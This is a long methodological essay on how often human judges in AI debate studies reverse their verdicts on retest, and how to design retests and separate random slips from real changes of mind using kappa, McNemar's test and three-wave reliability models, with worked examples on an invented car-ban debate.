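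When annotators labeled dialogues a second time, they kept 65% of their labels on average. Their agreement with themselves was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with about 0.32 for their agreement with one another. The psychologists and communication experts among them were more consistent with themselves, at 0.51. These figures can't be converted into a reversal rate, because annotators could choose several of 20 techniques for each dialogue, so their two answers could differ slightly in many ways.

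Some of the changes may have been improvements. When Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, it matched the annotators' labels on other dialogues better if the examples came from the second round (0.536 against 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gain is small, but it suggests the annotators were learning the task. Debate judges who see many transcripts might likewise change an early verdict because they have got better at judging.

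A longer gap may allow more change. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) had two annotators rate the subjectivity of 250 texts again after four months. The correlations between their old and new ratings were only 0.58 and 0.42. However, 220 of the texts were chosen because one annotator's original rating had been far from the others'. Unusual ratings are more likely than most to be flukes, so many of these would have moved back towards the average however long the gap was. A debate researcher who retested only the most disputed verdicts would likewise overestimate how often people change their answers.

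People can also change their answers within a single session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team labelled phrases in research papers as annoying or legitimate, and some phrases came up again without warning. The annotators gave repeated phrases the same label as before 76% to 84% of the time. The remaining 16% to 24% are not all reversals, since the annotators could also answer "unsure".

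Other judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points on a five-point scale, so at most a third of the ratings can have moved by a whole point. The average change in the sacrificial dilemmas was about 0.95 points, but on a seven-point scale.

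A person can be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the work months later, the divisions were much the same but the labels differed. One expert's results are only an illustration, but a debate judge could similarly pick out the same decisive exchange twice and draw different conclusions from it.

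### Random answers or noisy questions?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what this kind of instability means. Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been less alike after four years than after two, but the correlations were about the same. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and most of the others answered as if at random. He thought they had no real opinion on the issue and gave an answer because an interviewer asked for one.

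Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were mainly at fault. Someone with a steady attitude to government can still answer a vague question differently in each interview, because a different example comes to mind. This kind of noise is no greater after four years than after two, so it would produce the same pattern. After Achen corrected for it statistically, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. He also found that educated and politically interested people gave answers almost as noisy as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if the noise comes from people who have never thought about politics.

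Both accounts can produce the same reversal rate. Suppose 14% of verdicts on the car ban reverse. On Converse's account, 28% of the judges might answer at random, with half of them changing sides, while the other 72% never change. On Achen's, every judge might have a definite leaning and express it 92% of the time. In the first case, a developer would want to identify and exclude the judges who answer at random. In the second, asking each judge several times and taking the majority answer would recover nearly all of their leanings. Telling these cases apart takes at least three rounds of answers and a statistical model.

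The kidney study suggests that neither account is enough by itself. Its questions specified every relevant fact about the patients, so vagueness can't be the main reason people wavered on the hard pairs. The participants weren't answering at random either, since they were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs. A third explanation fits better, which is that people have real priorities, but these don't clearly favour either patient. All three explanations probably apply to the car ban. Some judges won't care about it, some will wonder whether it covers taxis and delivery vans, and others will understand it but find the decision close.

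### What to expect from debate judges

A reasonable starting guess is that 10% to 20% of people will reverse their answer to a contested two-answer question when asked again about a week later with no new information. That covers most of the range for the sacrificial dilemmas and the converted figures for the hard kidney pairs. For questions on which nearly everyone agrees, the kidney results suggest a rate of 1% or 2%. A judge who finds the two sides evenly matched could reverse up to half the time.

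These figures could be too high or too low for debates. Two skilled debaters may make a question seem closer than it did before, and people change their answers most often on close questions. Judges may also forget the arguments that decided their verdict, while the participants in these studies saw the whole dilemma each time. On the other hand, someone who has spent ten minutes on a transcript and written a justification may remember the verdict and want to stand by it, whereas people typically spent about six seconds on each repeated kidney choice. There is little evidence about which effects are stronger, and the moral psychology evidence comes mainly from online volunteers in Britain and the United States deciding imaginary cases.

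The uncertainty matters most when a researcher wants to show that something other than time changed the verdicts. If the background rate is 15%, 100 judges will usually produce between 8 and 22 reversals by chance. So if 20 of them reverse after reading the traffic counts, a survival rate of 80%, the reading may not be the cause, because simply asking again might have produced the same result. Even 25 reversals, against 15 in a group of 100 judges who read nothing, would not quite reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

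## Designing the retest

Reversal rates from studies of trolley problems and kidney patients give only a rough idea of how often debate judges would change their verdicts, so a debate study needs to measure its own rate. The researcher has to make most of the design decisions before the first session, because nobody can add a control group once the judges have answered.

### What to repeat

Suppose a judge reads a debate about the car ban and decides in favour of it. Three weeks later, the researcher could ask the judge the question again without the transcript, show the same transcript again before asking, or have the same two AI systems hold a new debate on the question. *Studies on Reliability and Measurement Error of Measurements in Medicine* (2023), a guide for medical researchers, explains that such designs differ in which sources of variation change between measurements.

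If the researcher asks only the question, the judge has to answer from memory. She may remember one striking traffic figure, or just the conclusion, mixed with her earlier views on car bans. This version suits a researcher who wants to know whether a verdict lasts in ordinary life, where people rarely reread the arguments.

Rereading the transcript removes most of the forgetting, which makes this version the purest test of the judge's own consistency.

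A fresh debate isn't strictly a retest, because it may contain arguments the judge hasn't seen. It is still worth running, because the same AI systems could have produced many different transcripts. The opponent of the ban might mention disabled drivers in one debate and forget them in the next. If 12% of judges reverse their verdict after rereading and 20% after a fresh debate, roughly 8 percentage points come from differences between the debates. The true figure could be higher, because the first debate may still influence judges when they read the second. A developer who trains a system on one transcript per question might therefore be using a verdict that an equally careful judge would not have reached after another run of the same debate.

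Different judges should receive each version, because someone who has just answered the bare question is likely to give the same answer after rereading the transcript a few minutes later.

### How long to wait

The wait should be long enough for most judges to forget their first verdict. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites a 1990 study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an earlier survey answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. *Memory Effects* (Rettig, Blom and Höhne, 2023) reports that people reproduced their answers in 61% of cases after 20 minutes, the minimum wait some survey researchers have recommended. A retest at the end of the same session is therefore of little use.

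People can also reproduce an answer because their opinion hasn't changed, or by luck. Rettig and Struminskaya tried to separate these explanations in a study of 3,809 members of a German survey panel, who answered questions about the environment on a scale from 0 to 10. Four months later, the researchers asked the members whether they remembered their answers and had them repeat or estimate each one. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases and gave the same number in 34% of those. When they said they didn't remember, they gave the same number 27% of the time. The 7-point difference is an estimate of what memory contributed. Since it applies to only 31% of cases, memory would explain about 2% of all answers (0.31 × 0.07).

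Debate judges may remember more than this, because a side is easier to recall than a number. In the German study, people were also better at recalling answers at the ends of the scale, at least for beliefs and attitudes, so the most confident judges may be the hardest to retest. But remembering an answer doesn't always affect the next one. Rettig and Struminskaya mention an experiment in which people repeated a test after 17 to 25 days. Encouraging or discouraging the reuse of earlier responses made a negligible difference to their consistency.

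Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested a similar interval in 2008. They asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging two guesses cancels some of the error if they are wrong in different ways, so a larger gain from averaging suggests the guesses are more independent. When the second guess came immediately, the mean squared error fell from 555 for the first guess to 508 for the average of the two. When it came three weeks later, the error fell from 542 to 447.

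Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Belgium. Averaging the two guesses helped again, but the improvement over the first guess was almost the same with the delay (50 points) as without it (48). The improvement over the second guess was larger after the delay, so they describe the evidence for waiting as mixed.

Part of the difficulty is that the gain from averaging also depends on how accurate each guess was, and the delayed second guesses in the Belgian study were clearly worse than the first ones. The published averages allow a more direct comparison. If a person's two errors are e₁ and e₂, the squared error of the average guess is

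(e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂) / 4.

The last term in the brackets measures how much the two guesses err together. Dividing the mean of e₁e₂ by the square root of the product of the two mean squared errors gives a score of 1 for identical errors and 0 for errors with no overlap. The score fell from 0.70 without a delay to 0.55 with a three-week delay in the original experiment, and from 0.80 to 0.69 in the replication. The delay therefore seems to have made the guesses more independent in both studies. The evidence is limited because Steegen and colleagues recruited their two groups in different ways, and because estimating a percentage of airports is not much like reaching a verdict on a car ban.

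One survey methodologist cited by Rettig and Struminskaya suggests waiting two years before the retest to rule out memory effects. But in two years the city might elect a new council and build a tram line, which could give a judge good reasons to reverse her verdict.

Polit's *Getting serious about test–retest reliability* (2014) criticises health researchers for choosing retest intervals without evidence. Debate researchers could collect that evidence by randomly assigning judges to return after either two or six weeks. Forgetting the first verdict and learning new facts should both make reversals more common, so if the two groups repeat their verdicts about equally often, forgetting and new facts probably have little effect. Until someone does this, three or four weeks seems a reasonable compromise for testing consistency. To test durability, researchers have to wait as long as the developer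 needs the verdict to last, which may be months.

### Disguising the repeated question

Researchers can make a repeated question harder to recognise by changing superficial details, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did with their characters' names. They can also hide it among dozens of others, as Boerstler and colleagues did in the kidney study. As an attention check, each session also included two pairs in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and the researchers discarded the whole session if someone failed the check.

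Debates are too long for so many extra questions, since reading 60 at about 11 minutes each would take 11 hours. A judge could instead read six in the first session, which would take a little over an hour, and six in the second, two of them repeated and four new. The researcher can rename the debaters and the city but should keep every fact that matters to the decision, since a car ban is a different proposal in a city without a metro. Swapping the order of the speakers is riskier, because order alone can change verdicts. If a random half of the judges see the speakers swapped, the difference in reversals between the halves shows how much order mattered.

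Judges need to know that there will be a second session, but not that it will repeat the questions. Steegen and colleagues told their participants only that there would be a second session. After the new verdict, the researcher can ask judges whether they recognised the debate and which side they remember choosing. If judges who remember a debate on car bans are more consistent than those who don't, memory may be the cause, but they may also have stronger views on the subject.

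The researcher should not remind judges of their first verdict. Survey researchers sometimes show people an earlier answer and ask whether anything has changed, which is efficient for facts such as someone's job. But people tend to go along with the old answer and report too little change. Asking people to criticise their earlier answer can make the new one less accurate. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes experiments in which people who had to consider whether their first guess was too high or too low made more extreme and less accurate second guesses than people who did not.

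### Comparison groups

The simplest comparison group answers the question on both dates without reading anything. Its reversal rate is the background rate for these judges and this question. Comparing the group's overall support for the ban between the two dates also shows whether news in the meantime has moved opinion.

In a consultancy group, half the judges should read the case for the ban and the other half the case against it. If they reverse their verdicts more often than debate judges do, an opponent's objections may help verdicts last.

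Another group should spend the same amount of time on neutral reading. The experiments on British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had a comparable control group, which chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. This accounts for the effect of talking to an AI system, but not of spending a quarter of an hour thinking about the policy. Reading a plain description of the proposed ban would account for that too, although it is hard to write one that favours neither side.

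Giving a verdict may make people less likely to change it later, because they like to appear consistent. To measure this effect, the researcher needs a group that reads the debate at the first session but gives its first verdict three weeks later. Comparing this group's total support for the ban with that of the other debate judges is not enough, because giving an early verdict would make both supporters and opponents less likely to switch, which could leave the totals unchanged.

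One solution is to vary which side has the stronger AI debater. Suppose that of the judges asked immediately after the debate, 65% support the ban when the stronger system argues for it and 45% when it argues against. Three weeks later, this 20-point gap has shrunk to 12 points among those judges, but is only 6 points among judges answering for the first time. Giving an early verdict would then have doubled the effect that remained after three weeks. Judges may have stuck to their early verdicts out of stubbornness, or answering may have made them think harder about the arguments and so remember them better. Either way, the 12-point gap overstates how much of the effect would have lasted if nobody had asked for an early verdict.

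### What to ask judges

If judges can only answer "for" or "against", a shift in confidence in the ban from 51% to 49% looks the same as a shift from 95% to 5%. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 distinguishes the two. A number on a long scale is probably also harder to remember than a side. In the studies that Rettig and colleagues review, 88% of people reproduced an answer on a five-point scale within one survey, compared with 60% on an eleven-point scale.

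Some judges will choose an "undecided" option to save effort, and developers may need an answer anyway. The researcher can still offer the option and then ask undecided judges which side they would choose if they had to. It is best to decide how to count these answers before seeing the data. Readers need both the reversal rate and the rate of repeat agreement. If 8 judges in 100 switch sides and another 10 move into or out of "undecided", the reversal rate is 8% but repeat agreement is only 82%.

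Written reasons can show whether a judge who kept her verdict still holds it on the same grounds. But writing them takes effort and may strengthen memory and commitment. A sensible design would have a random half of the judges write reasons at the first session and all of them at the last, each time after giving their verdict.

### Judges who do not return

Some judges will skip the second session, and they may be the ones whose verdicts were least stable. For instance, a judge with little interest in the car ban may be more likely both to change their verdict and to ignore the invitation.

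Suppose 200 judges give a first verdict and, if all of them were retested, 160 would keep it and 40 would reverse it. True repeat agreement is then 80%. If 90% of the judges who would keep their verdict return for the retest, but only 60% of those who would reverse it do, the researcher sees 144 unchanged verdicts and 24 reversals. Repeat agreement then appears to be 86% (144 of 168).

The researcher doesn't know what the 32 missing judges would have said, but can calculate the extremes. If all of them had reversed, agreement would be 72% (144 of 200), and if none had, it would be 88% (176 of 200). In general, if a share r of the judges return and a share a of those repeat their verdict, true agreement lies between

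ra and ra + (1 − r).

The distance between these bounds equals the share of judges who are missing. The table below uses return rates from three of the studies above and assumes in each case that 85% of returning judges repeat their verdict.

| Study | Wait | Participants who returned | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rettig and Struminskaya | 4 months | 3,928 of 4,294 (91%) | 78% | 86% |
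| Steegen and colleagues | 3 weeks | 171 of 231 (74%) | 63% | 89% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 (69%) | 58% | 90% |

Excluding participants widens the bounds further. Steegen and colleagues also excluded 31 of the people who returned, mostly for clicking away from the experiment's window, which lowered the usable share to 61%.

The extremes are unlikely, so it also helps to report an estimate between them. If the 32 missing judges in the example had reversed twice as often as those who returned, agreement would be about 83%. That is still above the true figure of 80%, because half of the missing judges would actually have reversed.

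Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to an AI system were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. They also reweighted their results, giving more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. These checks support their comparison between AI and human persuaders, but similar checks would be less useful for estimating repeat agreement. If people whose verdicts waver drop out of every group at the same rate, the groups remain comparable, but verdicts in all of them look more stable than they are. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded.

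It is better to lose fewer judges in the first place. The German panel pays €4 for each survey and a €10 bonus for completing all six in a year. The bonus alone doesn't explain the panel's 91% return rate, since many members had belonged for years, but paying debate judges more for the second session than for the first is inexpensive to try. Reminders also help, and they give some evidence about the missing judges. If those who return only after two reminders have reversed their verdicts more often than the rest, those who never return probably would have too.

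### A sample protocol

A study of the car ban and similar questions could run as follows:

1. Before recruiting anyone, define a reversal and decide how much repeat agreement would be enough for the intended use.
2. Recruit judges for two paid sessions three weeks apart, and randomly assign them to debate, consultancy, neutral reading, no reading, or debate with a delayed first verdict.
3. In the first session, give each judge six questions. Everyone outside the delayed group states a verdict and a confidence level for each.
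4. In the second session, mix two of those questions with four new ones. Half of the debate judges see only the question, and half reread the transcript with the names changed.
5. After the last verdict, ask for reasons, what judges have read or heard about the topic since the first session, and whether they remember their earlier answers.
6. Send two reminders to judges who haven't returned, and report repeat agreement for each group with its bounds.

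The number of judges depends on the precision required. To estimate a repeat agreement of p to within a margin of h, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

For an expected agreement of 85% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, each version of the retest needs 196 returning judges. If 75% of judges return, the researcher has to recruit 262 per version. These figures assume one repeated question per judge. A second question would add some information, but less than a second judge would, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

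Comparing groups takes more people. A study needs about 250 returning judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 15% and 25%.

Recruiting more judges does not reduce the uncertainty caused by drop-out, however. With 262 judges and a 75% return rate, the margin of error is ±5 points, but the result could vary by 25 points depending on how the missing judges would have answered. Doubling the number of judges would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points and leave that 25-point range unchanged, so the money would be better spent on persuading the original judges to come back.

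## Separating random change from a change of mind

After the second round, the researcher has two verdicts from each judge and has to work out what any differences mean. Suppose 200 judges read a debate about the car ban, gave a verdict, and answered again three weeks later after rereading the transcript. To keep the example simple, all of them returned. Their verdicts, which are invented, were as follows.

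| | For the ban at retest (A) | Against at retest (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For at first (A) | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Against at first (B) | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

Thirty-four judges, or 17%, reversed their verdicts. If the question has a right answer, the judges' average accuracy can be at most 91.5%. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds for a reason, and others may have wavered. None of the standard statistics for a table like this can separate the two groups.

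### Repeat agreement, kappa and net drift

Repeat agreement is 83%, since 166 of the 200 judges gave the same verdict twice. Some of that agreement would occur even if the two verdicts were unrelated. At first 55% of judges chose A, and on the retest 52% did. If the retest verdicts were shuffled among the judges, about 28.6% of judges (0.55 × 0.52) would match on A and 21.6% (0.45 × 0.48) would match on B. The expected chance agreement is therefore 50.2%.

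Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement, p₀, with the chance agreement, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.83 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.66.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. An evenly split panel would have a kappa of 0.66 if 66% of its judges never changed their verdict and the other 34% tossed a coin each time, but many other panels would produce the same figure.

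Kappa is most useful for comparing questions on which judges are similarly divided. When nearly everyone gives the same verdict, kappa can be low even if few judges change theirs. Suppose that, of 200 judges on another question, 190 say A both times, 2 say B both times, and 4 switch in each direction. Repeat agreement is 96%, much higher than before, but chance agreement is now 94.2%, so kappa falls to 0.31. If the two judges who said B twice had said A twice, agreement would still be 96%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. If all 200 had said A both times, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

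These values are low because very few judges started on the minority side and most of those switched, so the low values don't mean that the judges were erratic. It helps to report agreement separately for each starting side. On the lopsided question, 98% of the judges who first said A repeated it, but only 2 of the 6 who first said B did. On the car ban, the figures are 82% and 84%.

The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can also depend on which answers a researcher counts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 AI judges with human labels on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GPT-4.1-mini matched 83% of the labels on one benchmark, with a kappa of 0.43, while GPT-4o-mini matched 83% on another, with a kappa of 0.62. The first benchmark includes ties, and the researchers calculated the percentage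 without the pairs that people had labelled as ties, which may explain some of the difference. A debate researcher who offers an "undecided" option should treat it the same way in both calculations.

Neither repeat agreement nor kappa shows whether the panel as a whole moved. McNemar's test addresses this by ignoring the 166 judges who kept their verdict and comparing the two kinds of reversal:

(20 − 14)² / (20 + 14) = 36 / 34 ≈ 1.06.

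If reversals were equally likely in both directions, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 1.06, so the test shows no sign of net drift. A split of 23 to 11 would have pushed it above 3.84. But the test can't establish that opinion stayed the same. Support for the ban fell by 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3.

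When judges switch verdicts in both directions, the test can also miss a drift that it would detect if fewer judges switched. If 6 judges had moved from A to B and none from B to A, support for A would again have fallen by 3 points, but this time the test would have detected the change.

### Why two verdicts are not enough

At least two explanations could each account for all the reversals in the table. Perhaps every judge has a fixed view of the car ban but mistakenly gives the opposite verdict 10% of the time. A judge then gives two different verdicts if she makes this mistake on exactly one occasion, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. We would then expect 36 reversals, split evenly between the two directions, and the actual 34 are well within the range of chance. Or perhaps nobody made a mistake and 34 people changed their minds, some because they found the traffic figures less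 convincing on a second reading and others because they found them more convincing.

Asking the same person twice measures error and true change at once. Smith and Stephenson call this the fundamental problem with retests. *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* examines the problem using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

Recruiting more judges would not help separate slips from lasting changes, because the table's four counts add up to a known total and would still supply only three independent numbers. A model that allows for both slips and lasting changes needs at least four: the share of judges who really supported the ban at the start, the slip rate, and the chances of a real change in each direction. Many combinations of these values fit the table equally well.

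### What a third verdict adds

Suppose the researcher asks the judges a third time (a third "wave", in survey terms) after another three weeks. How the 34 judges who reversed answer this time depends on why they reversed.

If every judge has a fixed view and slips with the same probability e each time, a reversal means that one of the two verdicts was a slip. The slip is equally likely to have come at either wave. Half of the 34 should therefore now be on the side they really favour, and they will switch back only if they slip again, which has probability e. The other half are on the wrong side by their own lights, and will switch back unless they slip again, which has probability 1 − e. The overall chance of switching back is

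½e + ½(1 − e) = ½.

Half should switch back whatever the slip rate is, because the rate cancels out. This holds even if some judges slip more often than others, because it is true of each judge separately.

Most of the judges who gave the same verdict twice are on the side they favour, so few of them should move. The chance that one of them changes at wave three is

e(1 − e) / [(1 − e)² + e²],

which is about 11% when e is 10%. If instead every reversal is a lasting change of mind, none of the 34 will switch back.

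| Judges | Predicted to switch at wave three if all change is slips | Predicted if all change is lasting | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 who reversed at wave two | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| 166 who kept their verdict | 18 | Depends on how many new changes occur | 17 |

In the invented result, 13 of the 34 earlier switchers (38%) went back, so neither random slips nor changes of mind fully explain the switching. As a rough guide, if judges who slipped return half the time and judges who changed their minds never return, then about 26 of the 34 slipped and 8 changed their minds. The odds of switching at wave three are about five times as high for judges who had already switched as for those who had not, similar to the result in the study of sacrificial dilemmas.

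This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 34 people. The true rate of switching back could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 55%, so the number of lasting changes could be between zero and about 18. With 1,000 judges and the same percentages, the plausible share of reversals that are lasting would range from about 9% to 37%. Separating slips from changes of mind therefore requires far more judges than measuring the reversal rate alone.

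The prediction of one half also assumes that judges are equally careful at each wave. Suppose they slip 20% of the time at first, because the task is new to them, and 10% of the time afterwards. Then only 35% of those who reverse at wave two will switch back, so the effect of practice would look like a change of mind even though nobody's view has changed. One precaution is to give judges a few unrelated debates before the first verdict that counts.

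Remembered answers have a similar effect. If a fifth of the judges who reversed their verdict by accident repeat the new verdict from memory, and the rest behave as before, 40% will switch back instead of 50%. The accidental reversals that judges remember and repeat are hard to tell from changes of mind.

### How often opinion change lasts in surveys

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) apply the same reasoning to survey answers. They compare people who drift only temporarily from settled dispositions with people who update their opinions, so that any later change starts from the new opinion. Suppose a judge rates the car ban 40 out of 100 at the first wave and 60 at the second. If her disposition is settled, both ratings are equally informative about it, and the best guess for her third rating is their average, 50. If she has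 updated her opinion, the best guess is 60, whatever her first rating was.

Their equation allows for anything between these two extremes:

predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the ratings at the three waves, α is a constant, and β reflects how well the first two ratings predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if changes tend to disappear and moves towards 1 if they last. Random error pulls φ towards 0.5, so the method is better at detecting lasting change than at ruling it out.

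Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years. Most of the change they found looked temporary. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They had 536 sets of three-wave data, because most of the questions appeared in three separate panels. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, pointed to lasting change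 in every panel. The gun result is reassuring for the method, since a gun normally stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

These are percentages of questions, not of people. Neither method can show what share of respondents changed their minds, and both may miss lasting change among a small minority. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also suggests that studies covering only a few years may miss lasting changes that follow major life events.

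The findings give some reason to expect that many reversals by debate judges will be temporary, but the survey respondents had not been given the strongest arguments on both sides just before they answered. If debates persuade people as intended, lasting change should be more common among debate judges than among people answering a routine survey.

### Reliability and stability of ratings

Ratings contain more information than verdicts, and researchers can analyse them with correlations. For comparing two waves, an intraclass correlation is often better than an ordinary one. It measures the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between judges. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares, but one version of the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement. If everyone's support for the ban rises by exactly 10 points, and the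 standard deviation between judges is 20 points, that version gives 0.89 rather than 1.

Like kappa, though, a two-wave intraclass correlation mixes noise with changes of mind. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to separate them with three waves. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the derivation. Each rating consists of a true view plus random error. The correlation between two waves is then the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the stability of the true views between those waves. Writing ρ for reliability and s for stability,

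r₁₂ = ρs₁₂, r₂₃ = ρs₂₃, and r₁₃ = ρs₁₂s₂₃.

There are three correlations and three unknowns, so some simple algebra gives

reliability = r₁₂r₂₃ / r₁₃,

stability from wave one to wave two = r₁₃ / r₂₃,

stability from wave two to wave three = r₁₃ / r₁₂.

Suppose our 200 judges also rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100, and the correlations were 0.66 between the first two waves, 0.70 between the last two, and 0.62 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.66 × 0.70 / 0.62, or about 0.75. Stability is about 0.89 between the first two waves and 0.94 between the last two. Roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings at any one wave is therefore noise, and the judges' true views shifted only a little relative to one another. A researcher with only the first two waves might have taken the correlation of 0.66 as the reliability and concluded that about a third of the variation was noise.

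The two readings can differ much more when something happens between waves. Valera describes 74 adults who took a knowledge test before and immediately after a three-day course on family planning, and again six months later. The correlation between the first two tests was only 0.59, but Heise's method gave a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of about 0.60. On this analysis, the correlation was low because people had learned different amounts, not because the test was poor. The same could happen if judges read new evidence between two ratings.

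Heise's formulas depend on several assumptions:

- Ratings are equally reliable at every wave.
- Errors at different waves are unrelated to one another and to the judges' true views.
- A judge's next view depends on her current one, and her earlier views have no further influence.

A debate could easily break the assumption of equal reliability across waves. If it pushes supporters and opponents further apart, the same amount of random error becomes a smaller share of the total variation, and reliability rises. Valera also presents a version by David and James Wiley that assumes constant error instead of constant reliability, so it estimates reliability separately for each wave. In the family planning study the estimates were 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96, so the choice of assumption made little difference there.

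Remembered answers are a more serious problem because they make errors at different waves correlated. Suppose judges partly remember their latest rating, which raises the correlation between neighbouring waves by 0.05 but leaves the one between the first and third unchanged. The correlations become 0.71, 0.75 and 0.62. Estimated reliability rises from 0.75 to 0.86 and the estimated stabilities fall to 0.83 and 0.87, so the judges seem to change their minds more than they do. If memory instead raised all three correlations by 0.05, estimated reliability would be 0.79 and the stabilities would barely change.

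The assumption about earlier views fails if judges keep returning to a settled position. For example, a judge who generally dislikes traffic might support the ban less for a month after a bad bus journey, then return to her usual view. Her dislike of traffic still influences her later ratings, whatever she said last time. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, which examines Heise's type of model, finds that minor violations of this assumption can severely bias the reliability estimate, and that estimates can vary widely between samples, especially when views are unstable.

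Variation between samples can even produce impossible results, such as a stability estimate above 1 in Valera's second example, which had 30 high school students. Estimates from 200 judges vary less, but chance could still easily produce the gap between correlations of 0.66 and 0.62. The stability of 0.94 between the second and third waves therefore does not prove that any judge's view changed in that period.

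The calculation takes seconds, and R Documentation's *heise* describes a free function for it. With more than three waves, the function uses the first, middle and last by default. A fourth wave is better used to check the model by comparing its predictions with the judges' answers.

### Hidden views behind yes-or-no verdicts

A verdict for or against the ban has no scale on which to measure small errors, so researchers use a latent Markov model instead. The model assumes that each judge has a hidden, or "latent", view that may change between waves, and gives a verdict that usually but not always matches it. The "Markov" assumption, which Heise's model also makes, is that a judge's next view depends only on the current one. A computer then searches for the slip rates (how often verdicts don't match views) and chances of change that make the observed verdicts most likely.

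Three waves produce eight possible patterns, from AAA to BBB, whose shares give seven independent numbers. A full model with two hidden views also has seven parameters: the share who start in favour, a slip rate for each side, and four chances of change, one for each direction in each interval. The model can fit the data, but there is no spare information to test whether it is right. A researcher with three waves usually has to simplify it, for instance by assuming that both sides slip equally often.

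We can solve a simple version by hand for the invented data. Assume that the panel is evenly split, as it nearly is, that everyone has the same slip rate e, and that hidden views change with probability c in either direction. If R is the share of judges who give different verdicts at two waves, then

1 − 2R = (1 − 2e)²(1 − 2c).

The share of judges whose verdicts differed was 17% between the first two waves, 15% between the last two, and 19% between the first and third. The left-hand side is therefore 0.66, 0.70 and 0.62, the same as the correlations between the ratings, and Heise's formulas apply again. They give a slip rate of about 7%, with about 6% of hidden views changing between the first two waves and about 3% between the last two.

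On these figures, about 10 of the 34 reversals at wave two reflect a real change of view and 24 are slips. The 10 is slightly higher than the rough estimate of 8 because this model allows for people who change their minds and then slip or change back.

The model can also estimate how likely it is that an individual judge really changed her mind. If she answers A, then B, then B, there is only about a 43% chance that she moved from A to B between the first two waves, even though her answers look like a clear change of mind. It is slightly more likely, at 52%, that she opposed the ban all along and answered A by mistake in the first wave. A researcher who interviews such judges about what persuaded them would be asking many of them to explain a change that never happened.

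### Different kinds of judges

So far, every judge in the model has had a definite view, as in Achen's account of unstable answers. If some judges have none, as Converse thought, three waves may not be enough to find them. Suppose that 34% of an evenly split panel toss a coin at every wave while the rest never change. As before, 17% will reverse at wave two, and half of those will switch back at wave three. A panel in which everyone has a fixed view but slips 9.4% of the time would produce the same results.

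A fourth wave separates the two. Coin-tossers often say A twice and B twice, which someone with a fixed view does only by slipping twice. About 13% of the panel with coin-tossers would split their verdicts evenly (26 of 200 judges), compared with about 4% of the panel with slips (9 of 200).

Hill and Kriesi, in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001), had four waves of answers from a Swiss survey about reducing pollution from cars. One of its six questions was about car-free zones. They analysed 669 people who answered all four times over nearly two years, and extended Converse's account to allow for lasting changes. Their model has three groups:

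- Opinion holders stay on one side throughout.
- Vacillating changers answer independently each time.
- Durable changers switch sides, or form an opinion for the first time, exactly once.

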